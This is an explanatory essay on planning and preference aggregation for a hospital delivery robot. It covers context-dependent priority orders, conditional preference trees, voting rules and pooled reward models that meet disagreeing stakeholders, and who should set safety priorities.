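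Describing the situation can also create the effect that the question is meant to detect. Like Slovic, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often construct their preferences when asked. Mentioning children may make contacts seem more important only for a moment. A useful control is to add a detail that should make no difference, such as the day of the week. If this also changes the answers, the manager is probably reacting to the wording.

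### Enough situations can explain anything

An interviewer who can invent situations after hearing a person's choices can explain away any contradiction between them. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves that N − 1 rankings can account for any choices among N options, as long as nobody has to say beforehand which ranking applies when.

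For the robot, four rankings are enough. If the manager picks P4 when all five policies are available, the rankings can start with P1, P3, P4 and P5, with P2 second in each. Whenever the manager picks one of those four policies, the ranking that starts with it fits the choice. If the manager picks P2, at least one other policy must have been unavailable, so a ranking that starts with a missing policy fits.

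Answers to pairwise questions are even easier to explain away, because every possible answer agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. An analyst can therefore account for any set of pairwise answers by assuming that the manager was thinking of an emergency when giving the ones that don't fit the usual ranking.

The interviewer should name the situation before hearing the manager's answer, then check that it also predicts the manager's later answers. The situation should also be one the robot can detect, because otherwise the robot cannot act on it.

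Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, puts a price on each extra ranking. The method chooses the number of rankings k that minimises

k + λεₖ,

where εₖ is the smallest number of choices that k rankings leave unexplained. An extra ranking is worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as mistakes. Suppose the manager makes 60 choices, each from three or more policies. One ranking leaves 14 unexplained, two leave 4 and three leave 3. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 3.8, 2.8 and 3.6, so the method settles on two.

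Liang applies this to earlier research on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. Five rankings could explain the purchases perfectly, but the fifth accounted for only eight observations, and Liang treats it as noise. The method recovers the right number of rankings only when mistakes are rare and the rankings lead to clearly different choices. Somebody also still has to choose λ.

### A separate order for each part of the state space

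Because the hospital's priorities depend on the situation, the robot needs a way to plan with more than one priority order. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, divide the states of a Markov decision process into parts and give each part its own priority order, with a slack for each objective. They call the result a lexicographic Markov decision process.

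Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is attentive, the car puts travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds that lets it favour roads where it can drive itself. If the driver is tired, it puts reducing the driver's effort first. Tiredness is part of the state, and an attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1 at each step. On a map of Boston, the car took a direct route with an attentive driver and a longer, self-driven route with a tired one.

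The planning algorithm handles one part at a time, applying the slacks in order of priority while holding the values in all other parts fixed. It repeats this for every part until the values stop changing.

Wray and colleagues prove that the process converges to one answer if the part with the largest remaining error always settles first and then stays fixed. This condition can hold when one part contains the destination and the others depend on it. It is less certain to hold in a hospital, where routes may cross in and out of the children's ward.

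They also prove that a single set of weights cannot always reproduce such a policy. In their four-state example, the desired actions in two states require the first objective to have a weight of exactly 1/3, while those in the other two require exactly 2/3.

### Contexts with a ranking of their own

A robot on the children's ward during an emergency is in two situations at once, and dividing up the states doesn't determine which order it should follow. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, address this with the contextual lexicographic Markov decision process. It adds four things to an ordinary process with several objectives:

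- a list of contexts
- a priority order for each context, and if necessary different rewards
- a ranking of the contexts themselves
- a map that assigns each state to one context

If several contexts apply to a state, the map uses the highest-ranked one. The hospital might choose these:

| Context, highest-ranked first | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Blocked minutes | Contacts | Deliveries |
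| Children's ward | Contacts | Blocked minutes | Deliveries |
| Service corridor | Deliveries | Contacts | Blocked minutes |

The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. **Plan for each context.** It computes one policy per context, as if that context applied everywhere, using the planning method of Wray and colleagues.
2. **Merge the policies.** In each state, the robot takes the action from the policy for that state's context.
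3. **Check that the robot can finish.** The goal gets a value of 1, and every other state gets the discounted average value of the states that follow it. A state with a value of 0 has no path to the goal, which Rustagi and colleagues call a conflict.
4. **Repair the conflicts.** The algorithm finds the lowest-ranked context that contains a conflict. It recomputes the policies for this context and any below it, while keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If conflicts remain, it includes the next context up and tries again.

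Merging can create a conflict even when each policy works on its own. Suppose the robot is in a service corridor outside the children's ward. The shortest route to the pharmacy goes through the ward, and a longer one goes through the basement. The service-corridor policy sends the robot into the ward. At the ward door, the children's-ward policy sends it back out to use the basement. After the merge, the robot goes back and forth forever, and both states have a value of 0.

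The repair keeps the ward's action and recomputes the service-corridor policy. Because entering the ward now leads straight back out, the new policy takes the basement. With a discount factor of 0.9, the basement has a value of 0.9, the corridor 0.81 and the ward door 0.73, so the check finds no conflict.

The repair is guaranteed to work only if a conflict-free policy exists for the given ranking. Suppose every way out of the ward carries a small risk of contact. A robot that ranks avoiding contact strictly first would do best by never moving, and recomputing lower-ranked contexts would not help. The hospital would have to allow some slack on contacts or set a saturation level for them.

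The check is also lenient. It requires only some chance of reaching the goal, so a policy that reaches it one time in a hundred would pass.

### Inferring the context from expert runs

Sometimes nobody has written down which states belong to which context. Rustagi and colleagues infer this from a few runs by an expert, assuming that everything else is known, including the contexts, their orders and their ranking. The probability that state s belongs to context c is proportional to

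Σₐ Pr(r | s, a, c) × Pr(a | s, c, τ) × Pr(c | τ),

where a is an action, r the list of rewards observed and τ the set of expert runs.

The first factor is 1 if the observed rewards match those of context c, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the expert took action a and the policy for c also selects it, and 0 otherwise. The third is c's share among all the contexts that could explain the expert's action. Ties between contexts are resolved in favor of the highest-ranked one.

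If a nurse steers the robot back out of a doorway, and only the children's-ward policy would do that, the algorithm labels the doorway as children's ward. If the nurse drives straight on, and both the emergency and service-corridor policies would do the same, the action doesn't distinguish the two policies, and the rewards may not either. The algorithm can then label an ordinary corridor as an emergency. For states that the expert never visited, it uses only the rewards.

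### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: an underwater robot that collects samples near coral, a warehouse robot that shares narrow corridors with workers, and a taxi that can drive itself on some roads. Each task had five versions, with results averaged over 100 trials. The table gives the share of trials that reached the goal.

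| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, adapted to contexts | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Merged policies without repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Merged policies with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, contexts inferred from 10 runs | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

The repair clearly matters, and it removed every conflict. But when the taxi had to infer its contexts, it reached its goal in only 62.8% of trials, with a spread of about 36 points, even though the check found no conflicts. Rustagi and colleagues attribute this to wrongly inferred contexts.

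They also ran the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with five trials per method. The robot never reached the goal without the repair. With it, the robot scored 0.90 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for keeping out of workers' way, where 1 is the best attainable. When it inferred the contexts, the scores were 0.88 and 0.99.

These are good results for a planning method, but they don't show that people can supply the priorities. The researchers wrote the contexts, orders and rankings themselves, and the "expert" was a program that already knew all of them. A real nurse may follow none of the listed orders, but the method would still assign each state to one of them.

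### Would the orders survive a safety review?

Rustagi and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a car driving through a city. In a construction zone, the car's first priority is avoiding uneven surfaces, followed by pedestrian safety and then speed. Taken literally, this order means the car should pass closer to a worker on foot to avoid a little more gravel, however great the danger to the worker. A safety review should reject this order. Construction zones have people on foot, and a rough surface matters largely because it can damage the car or make it harder to control.

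On the highway, the car puts travel time above everything else because highways are typically free of pedestrians. This priority order relies on a prediction that nobody will be on foot, which is wrong when a driver gets out of a broken-down car.

The hospital's table has the same flaw. In an emergency, the robot would knock over a patient with a walking frame if this cleared the corridor a few seconds sooner. A safer design ranks a limit on serious harm first in every context and lets only the lower priorities vary. "No falls" could apply everywhere, while avoiding a brush against someone's sleeve could rank below clearing the corridor during an emergency.

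The ranking of contexts also needs review, because it settles cases that people may not have considered. If emergencies rank above the children's ward, a robot on that ward during an emergency prioritizes clear corridors over contact with children. If the hospital disagrees, it can add "emergency on the children's ward" as a separate context with its own order. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing contexts and orders raises ethical as well as technical questions, but their method has no procedure for answering the ethical ones.

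### The same preference with different stakes

The hospital may not need to reverse its priorities. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that a change of situation often alters how much a feature matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. For example, a person who wants a kitchen robot to be safe cares how close it gets to a hot stove but not to a cold one.

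The hospital might similarly have the single aim of avoiding harm to patients. A contact does more harm on the children's ward, and a blocked minute does more harm during an emergency. Suppose each delivery is worth 1 point. On the ward, each contact subtracts 40 points and each blocked minute subtracts 1, so P2 beats P4 by 48 points. In an emergency, each contact subtracts 10 and each blocked minute subtracts 20, so P4 beats P2 by 50. Ordinary exchange rates can therefore produce the same switch as two priority orders. To find out which of these the hospital has, the interviewer has to repeat the earlier test in each situation with ever larger gains.

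Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask about one feature at a time, with questions such as "In which of these two scenes does the robot better respect the distance from the stove?" In simulations, their method then needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the alternatives did, not counting the 100 or 300 preparatory answers that each method received.

Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences, answering 100 questions for each of two features. Their ratings of the result improved up to about 50 questions and then levelled off. Six of the twelve shared one general pattern for how far a robot carrying a sharp utensil should stay from a person, and the other six described five variations. Copying another hospital's contexts could therefore save some questions but miss what is particular to this hospital.

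### Conditional preference trees

The next priority can depend on the kind of option being compared. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop computer. If both options are laptops, she compares colour next, because she doesn't want a dull one at meetings. If both are desktops, she compares the disc drives. A conditional preference tree represents this by having separate branches for laptops and desktops.

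For the robot, the first branch might depend on whether it keeps blocked minutes to 10 or fewer. A robot that meets this limit could work on the wards, so the hospital compares contacts next. Any other robot would have to stay in the service corridors, where deliveries matter more. The resulting ranking is P4, P5, P3, P2, P1. No fixed order that starts with the same yes-or-no test produces this ranking, because comparing contacts second would rank P1 above P3, and comparing deliveries second would rank P5 above P4.

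The robot's table already contains all the information this tree needs. It has no column for contexts such as the children's ward, so the robot needs a map or a sensor to recognise them.

Trees can require far more questions than a fixed order. With n yes-or-no attributes whose better value is known, Booth and colleagues show that a fixed order takes log₂(n!) answers in the worst case, while a full tree takes

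Σ 2ᵏ log₂(n − k), for k from 0 to n − 1.

With three attributes, learning a fixed priority order takes about 3 answers, and learning one that depends on the situation takes about 4. With ten attributes, the numbers are about 22 and 747. The algorithm for learning a tree from examples is also sensitive to mistaken answers, because it is designed to fit every answer.

In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees From Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin learn preference trees from the options that people selected in the past, instead of asking them questions. But past selections can mislead in the same way as the robot's log.

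### How many questions the contexts cost

Ordering three objectives takes at most three error-free answers per situation. Suppose the hospital identifies five circumstances that might matter: an emergency, a children's ward, night-time, visiting hours and an infection outbreak. Any combination can occur, which gives 32 situations. Ordering the objectives separately for each one takes up to 96 answers.

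Ranking the contexts reduces the number of answers needed. The hospital needs one priority order for each of the five circumstances and one for ordinary times, which takes 18 answers. Ranking the five circumstances takes about 7 more, for a total of about 25. Asking every question three times to guard against slips would take about 75 answers instead of 288. Both figures would rise if saturation levels and limits also vary by context.

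The method needs fewer answers because it assumes that the highest-ranked circumstance overrides all the others. An emergency at night during an outbreak on the children's ward therefore gets the same priority order as any other emergency. The hospital could ask some extra questions to check the most common or most dangerous combinations and still need fewer answers overall.

If the manager is asked about each situation separately, each extra circumstance doubles the number of situations to cover. Finding out early which circumstances make no difference therefore reduces the number of questions. For example, if the manager gives the same answers for day and night, the hospital can stop distinguishing between them and cut the list from 32 situations to 16.

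### Situations nobody foresaw

In the method of Rustagi and colleagues, every state belongs to a listed context, so the robot cannot recognize that a situation is new. If a fire alarm that nobody has connected to the robot sounds on the children's ward, the robot still puts contacts first and may stop in the corridor the children need to escape through.

The hospital can add an "unknown" context for unusual sensor readings or alarms, with its own priority order and a person to call. One cautious choice is to combine the strictest level from every context, but here no policy meets both resulting limits, at most 2 contacts and at most 10 blocked minutes. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which level the robot should give up in the unknown context.

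Sometimes the robot cannot tell which of the known contexts applies, for example if it has lost its connection to the emergency system. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend ordered planning to agents that cannot fully observe their state. For this robot, P3 may be a reasonable compromise. It ranks third both on the children's ward and in an emergency, while P2 and P4 each rank first in one and fourth in the other. P3 misses the contact level by one and the corridor level by a minute and a half, so the hospital would have to accept missing both levels slightly to avoid missing either by more.

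## When people disagree about which safety requirement comes first

Conflicting priorities can come from different people as well as from different situations. Suppose three groups at the hospital rank the robot's objectives, and each group answers consistently:

- The ward nurses put contacts first, then blocked minutes, then deliveries.
- The emergency team puts blocked minutes first, then deliveries, then contacts.
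- The pharmacy puts deliveries first, then contacts, then blocked minutes.

If the groups vote on each pair of objectives, contacts beat blocked minutes, blocked minutes beat deliveries, and deliveries beat contacts, each by two to one. Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Each group's own ranking is consistent, so the interviewer has no mistaken answer to question, as there would be if one person had contradicted themselves.

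As with one person's cyclic answers, the outcome depends on which pair the groups compare first. If they start with contacts and blocked minutes, for example, contacts win but then lose to deliveries, which become the hospital's first priority. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons therefore chooses that priority.

With the original table, P5 wins a direct vote on the policies. The emergency team and the pharmacy both like it best because it has the fewest blocked minutes and the most deliveries, so it beats every other policy by two to one. But P5 also has the most contacts, and two of the three groups rank contacts above blocked minutes.

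### Limits that a majority supports and no policy meets

Suppose the hospital opens a new wing, where it wants at most 3 contacts, at most 10 blocked minutes and at least 110 deliveries. Three robots are available:

| Robot | Contacts | Blocked minutes | Deliveries | Limit it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 3 | 10 | 80 | Deliveries |
| Q2 | 3 | 20 | 110 | Blocked minutes |
| Q3 | 5 | 10 | 110 | Contacts |

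Each group would relax the limit on its lowest priority. The nurses would accept Q1, the pharmacy Q2 and the emergency team Q3. If the hospital has the groups vote on one limit at a time, every limit passes by two to one, but no robot meets all three. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If ten groups would each relax a different one of ten limits, every limit has 90% support.

Voting on the robots fails here too, because Q1 beats Q2, Q2 beats Q3 and Q3 beats Q1. P5's clear win depended on the original table, where fewer blocked minutes always go with more deliveries.

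### When the median works

A single threshold is easier to settle. Suppose the nurses want a contact limit of 2, the pharmacy 3 and the emergency team 5, and each group likes a limit less the further it is from its favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median, 3, wins a majority against any other limit, because the pharmacy and the emergency team prefer it to anything lower, and the pharmacy and the nurses prefer it to anything higher.

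The median also gives the groups no reason to exaggerate. If the nurses claim to want 0, the median stays at 3, but the average would fall from 3.3 to 2.7.

One group without a single peak can undo this. Suppose the nurses want a limit of 1 but prefer 6 to 3, because at 6 the hospital would have to pay someone to walk beside the robot. The pharmacy prefers 3, then 1, then 6, and the emergency team prefers 6, then 3, then 1. By two groups to one, 1 beats 6, 6 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, so no limit beats both of the others. An interviewer should therefore ask each group for its second choice as well as its favourite.

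Taking the median of each threshold separately can fail even when every group's preferences have a single peak. In the new wing, the medians of the three groups' favourite robots are 3 contacts, 10 blocked minutes and 110 deliveries, and no robot achieves all three.

Median limits can lose a majority vote even when they are attainable. Suppose three groups want limits on contacts and blocked minutes of (5, 10), (2, 13) and (1, 9), so the medians are (2, 10). If each group judges a proposal by its straight-line distance from its favourite, counting a contact the same as a minute, the first two groups would vote to loosen both limits to (3, 11).

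Having the groups vote on whole rows of the original table avoids these problems. The policies in the table are ordered from few contacts and few deliveries to many of both. If every group has a favourite row and likes other rows less the further they are from it, the hospital can choose the median of these favourites. If the favourites are P2, P3 and P5, the median is P3.

### What a pooled model does with two camps

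Many systems train a single Bradley-Terry model on everyone's answers instead of holding a vote. When the answers come from groups that disagree, this amounts to a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

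Suppose 80% of users are in this majority and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant gains users 3.2 points on average. But 80% of the answers favor leaving it out, so the model assigns mentioning it a utility 1.4 lower than leaving it out. The model treats the low-income students' answers as random mistakes, and nothing in its output shows that a fifth of users have a strong and consistent need.

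When two equally large groups disagree about which requirement comes first, the model treats the requirements as nearly tied, and more data doesn't correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited answers.

A Borda count also rewards lying. Suppose the earlier mixture of 55% emergency answers and 45% children's-ward answers, in which P4 narrowly beat P2, came from two groups of staff. The ward staff favour P2, but they can pretend to like P5, the robot with the most contacts, better than P4. P4 then drops from winning 66% of its comparisons to 55%, and P2 wins with 59%. If the emergency staff respond by putting P2 last, P4 wins again, but P5 comes second with 53%.

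Distributional preference learning, the remedy from the same researchers, can at least expose the disagreement. One version gives each option a a mean utility μ and a spread σ, and models the chance that somebody prefers a to b as

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)).

The spread represents variation between people or criteria, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish them. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. A drop like this can be used as a warning that a dataset combines different standards.

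The researchers then scored each answer using a value near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that some judgments rate very badly. On prompts designed to extract harmful replies, an ordinary model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best version of the cautious scoring reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A model trained on harmlessness alone reduced it to 4% but judged helpfulness no better than chance.

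### Comparing policies by volume

Adding up the groups' utilities requires a common scale. If the nurses score policies out of 200 and everybody else out of 100, the nurses' preferences count double. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses only each stakeholder's ranking of the policies, which doesn't change when somebody doubles their scores.

If the five rows were the only policies, choosing one would be simple. The ward staff and the emergency staff both rank P3 above two of the other four policies, while P2 and P4 each beat only one policy in one group's ranking. A rule that compares policies by the lower of their two counts and picks the highest therefore chooses P3, whatever the size of the two groups.

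There are infinitely many randomised policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting them. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The lists of frequencies for all policies form a convex shape with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. A stakeholder's score for a policy is the fraction of this shape's volume taken up by policies the stakeholder likes less.

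They prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, about 37%, with every stakeholder, however many there are. The proof uses the shape's centre of mass:

1. A stakeholder's total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies worth less than the centre lie on one side of a flat cut through it.
2. Grünbaum's inequality guarantees that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.
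3. Every stakeholder therefore prefers the centre to at least 37% of all policies.

The max-quantile rule takes into account what stakeholders want, which the centre does not. It starts with a trial score, calculates how much reward each stakeholder needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether one policy can satisfy them all. It then raises or lowers the trial score until it finds the highest one that a single policy can achieve for everyone.

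The same volumes can be used to define a proportional veto, in which a group with 40% of the votes can block any policy if its members all prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. With the five rows and two equal groups, each group could veto two policies. The ward staff would veto P4 and P5 and the emergency staff P1 and P2, which again leaves P3.

Some familiar voting rules become very hard to compute. For example, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can in general even approximate the policy that is the favourite of the most stakeholders. In practice, an optimisation program with one yes-or-no variable per stakeholder can handle moderate cases.

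The experiments simulate an inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and exaggerates or understates the cost of an incident by a random factor. The Gini index measures inequality between stakeholders, so lower values are more equal. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their scores, and higher values are better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 |
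|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Help the worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The two rules that use raw scores did badly because the random scales distorted their results. This is good evidence against adding up scores that nobody has put on a common scale. But rankings also discard real differences in how much people have at stake, so a nurse who dislikes P4 counts the same as a patient whom it could injure.

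The 37% guarantee is also weak for a safety decision. Most possible policies are terrible, such as having the robot circle the lift lobby all day, so a policy can beat many of them and still break every limit. Giving the robot another pointless action would also change the volumes, and perhaps the recommendation.

### A short list of compromises

If the hospital can put the groups' scores on a common scale, it still has to choose between a high average and protection for the worst-off group. The generalised p-mean covers the range between them. For N groups with positive scores x₁ to x_N, it is

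f(x, p) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the lowest score. At p = 0 the formula gives way to Nash welfare. Suppose the hospital is considering three policies, scored by two groups:

| Policy | Ward staff | Emergency staff | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p = 0) | Lowest (p = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42.4 | 20 |
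| P3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| P4 | 30 | 85 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 30 |

P4 has the highest average score and narrowly the highest Nash welfare, while P3 has the highest minimum score. P2 isn't the best for any p, so the two groups can drop it without agreeing on what is fair.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for building a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly best one for every p up to 1. In the example, P3 alone achieves at least 87% of the best possible welfare for every p. A hospital that requires at least 90% also needs P4.

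The algorithm starts at a p so low that the p-mean nearly equals the lowest score, and finds the best policy there. It then searches for a higher p up to which that policy is guaranteed to stay within the chosen percentage of the best. It adds the best policy for that higher p to the portfolio and repeats the process until p = 1. Because the p-mean never falls as p rises, checking both ends of an interval is enough to cover every p in between. The portfolio's maximum size depends on the chosen percentage and the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not on the number of groups.

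On a simulated disaster-relief problem with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, four policies achieved 99.8% of the best welfare for every p tested. On a problem based on a maternal health programme in India, where staff choose which mothers to phone, two policies achieved 98.2%, compared with 54.5% for two policies picked at random. The search can require a lot of computation. Finding seven policies for the health programme required solving for the best policy 69 times, though a version that needs less computation reached 99.0% with seven.

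Two or three finished policies are much easier to discuss in a meeting than a value of p. But the shortlist depends on the scale of each group's scores, except at p = 0, where rescaling one group's scores doesn't change the ranking. The method also counts safety as one more source of welfare, so before running the algorithm, the hospital should remove any policy that breaks an agreed limit.

### One policy for each camp

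Sometimes people don't need a single compromise. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters and train a policy for each cluster. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means, for example on which of two runs is safer, but differ in how much weight they give it.

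Each person compares pairs of runs on each value separately and then overall. The program repeatedly assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall answers, then adjusts the clusters' weights and the shared measure of each value to fit the answers better. Meanwhile, it trains the agent, and people compare the agent's new runs so that their answers cover relevant behaviour.

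In a simulated fire, where 15 artificial people held five different sets of weights, the method found four or five clusters and matched 96.8% of people's overall preferences, compared with 92.2% for a method by Mu and colleagues that doesn't look for clusters. In a driving task with 28 people and 14 sets of weights, the method used only four to six clusters and matched 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for Mu and colleagues' method.

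The policies were less exact than the predictions. In the fire task, only 47% of the clusters' weights led to policies on the true Pareto front, although the others were close to it. Two clusters with different preferences also sometimes produced the same policy. All the people were simulated with fixed weights, so the tests don't cover a group with a limit or a strict priority order.

In the hospital, clustering is most useful where different groups can have different robots. The children's ward could have a cautious robot and the service corridors a fast one. In the main corridor, where everybody meets the same robot, clustering only helps describe the dispute more clearly. The assumption that everyone defines terms the same way may also fail there, if the nurses count a brushed sleeve as a contact and the pharmacy staff don't.

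### Safety as what a crowd has in common

People with different goals may still agree on what is dangerous. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) models each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. If a run has L steps and the personal part stays between −M and M at each step, the personal totals of two runs can differ by at most 2LM. If K is larger than that, everybody prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. With runs of 100 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 200.

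If everyone ranks all safe runs above all unsafe ones, even a single model trained on their pooled answers will do the same, given enough answers. But its ranking also reflects the personal tastes of whoever answered most. Lin and Brown prove that a group with a large enough share of the answers determines the entire ranking. With five options, a share above 80% is always enough.

Their method therefore learns behaviours instead of one pooled reward. It infers each person's preferences from a batch of answers and trains the agent to act on any of those preferences. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these behaviours from moment to moment and is rewarded only for the task. Since people avoid the unsafe steps whatever their preferences, the combined behaviour should avoid them too.

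In six simulated robot tasks, the method reduced violations by 97% to 98% compared with an agent that pursued only the task, and earned 92% to 93% of the reward of a learner that knew the true safety rule. An agent trained on an equally weighted sum of the task reward and a pooled reward earned 82% and committed more violations. When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the method's results barely changed.

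A script supplied all the preferences, and safety got worse when the researchers reversed some answers at random. The consensus is a bigger problem, because if only patients with walking frames consider a close pass dangerous, the model classifies their view as a personal preference and leaves it out of the shared rule. The model also gives every unsafe step the same penalty, so even if it learned that everyone in the hospital objects to contacts and to blocked corridors, it could not rank the two when the robot must choose between them.

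### Disagreement about facts

The nurses and the emergency team may want the same thing but expect different consequences. Suppose the nurses believe that one contact in 5 injures somebody, and the emergency team believes it is one in 20. An interviewer can ask both groups which policy they would choose at each rate. If their answers match in both cases, they disagree only about the rate, and the hospital needs to check injury records rather than hold a vote.

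An agent that must act before such evidence arrives may have to serve people whose beliefs differ. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, when people share the same beliefs, an agent that serves them all efficiently must maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that this fails when beliefs differ.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan in advance. No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's values produce this plan, because who gets the cake depends on its colour, as in a bet.

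In general, an efficient agent uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and gives person i a weight proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(what the agent has observed),

where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that person i gave to those observations. Priority shifts towards whoever predicted better.

Suppose the nurses and the emergency team start with equal weights. If the first ten contacts cause no injuries, the nurses' weight falls to 15%. If three of the ten cause injuries, it rises to 95%.

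This would be a poor rule for patients. Their safety would count for less because the nurses who spoke for them had been too pessimistic, even though the patients' interests had not changed. The theorem describes what informed parties would find attractive before they know who is right, which doesn't make the result fair. It also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell suggest working on ways for the parties to share information first.

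### Who should decide

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to settle disagreements that remain once the facts are as clear as they can be. Designers can write one utility function for all stakeholders in advance, but it may well represent average preferences and neglect minorities. Or they can train a range of policies and let the stakeholders choose by consultation or a vote, which takes time and is subject to the weaknesses of voting. Either way, the objectives have to include everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, which is a reason to consult patients early.

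The argument for letting the people at risk decide is that they bear the harm. A pharmacist who gets ten more deliveries made has little reason to notice an extra bruise on the ward. But patients are on both sides of this dispute, because the robot could hit some of them while others are waiting for medicine or an emergency team. Many are too ill to answer, and next year's patients can't be asked yet. They need representatives, and the hospital has to decide who will choose those representatives.

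Experts know more about how often contacts cause falls and how much a blocked corridor delays treatment. This gives them authority on estimates such as the injury rate, but not on how many bruises a faster delivery is worth. A committee that mixes the two questions can present a value judgment as a technical finding.

Regulators can set the same minimum for every hospital, enforce it and answer to the public for it, much as Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. But a national rule cannot reflect the layout of a particular children's ward, and it may be years out of date.

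The staff who use the robot know these details and will be the first to notice when a priority causes trouble. They also benefit from its deliveries, so they shouldn't be the only ones to judge the risks to other people.

Each group has the strongest claim to a different part of the decision. Experts can estimate the harms, regulators can forbid the worst of them, and representatives of patients and staff can settle the remaining trade-offs. People will argue about where each group's authority ends, but dividing the decision this way is easier to defend than giving all of it to one group.

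### Votes, vetoes, strictest limits and negotiation

The participants also need a decision rule. Majority rule is quick and gives everyone an equal say, but it ignores how much each person stands to lose, which is its main fault for safety. Frail patients are a small share of those affected, and they could lose every vote to people whom the robot will never injure. Majority preferences can also form cycles, but the hospital can at least detect those.

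A veto protects a minority directly. But if the nurses can reject any option with more than 3 contacts and the emergency team any option with more than 10 blocked minutes, their vetoes together rule out every row of the original table. The hospital then keeps its previous arrangement, perhaps human porters, who also bump into people, and the group that most prefers that arrangement gains the most from refusing to agree. Restricting vetoes to serious harm, or giving each group a fixed number of vetoes, reduces this power.

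Adopting the strictest limit that anyone proposes for each objective lets the group with the most extreme demand set that limit, and groups that understand this will exaggerate. It also isn't always safer. A contact limit of 1 leaves only P1, which blocks emergency corridors for 30 minutes a day. If every limit is strict, there may be no policy that meets them all, and an engineer will have to decide in private which limit to break.

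Negotiation can find agreements that no vote on the original options would produce. The nurses might accept 4 contacts in the service corridors if the robot stays off the children's ward during visiting hours. Each side gives way where it cares less, whereas a vote doesn't record how much each side cares. But the outcome also reflects bargaining power. A surgical department that can threaten to stop using the robot will get better terms than patients who cannot, and two groups can always agree to shift a risk onto a third that isn't part of the negotiation. The damage can be limited by publishing the terms and by setting a ceiling on serious harm that no agreement can raise.

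A negotiated order can also depend on facts the groups disagree about. They could agree to put blocked minutes first for now, and to move contacts above them if more than one contact in ten causes an injury over the next six months. Both groups can sign because the nurses expect this change to happen and the emergency team expects that it won't. As with the cake, the agreement works as a bet, but here the priority changes only if contacts turn out to be more harmful.
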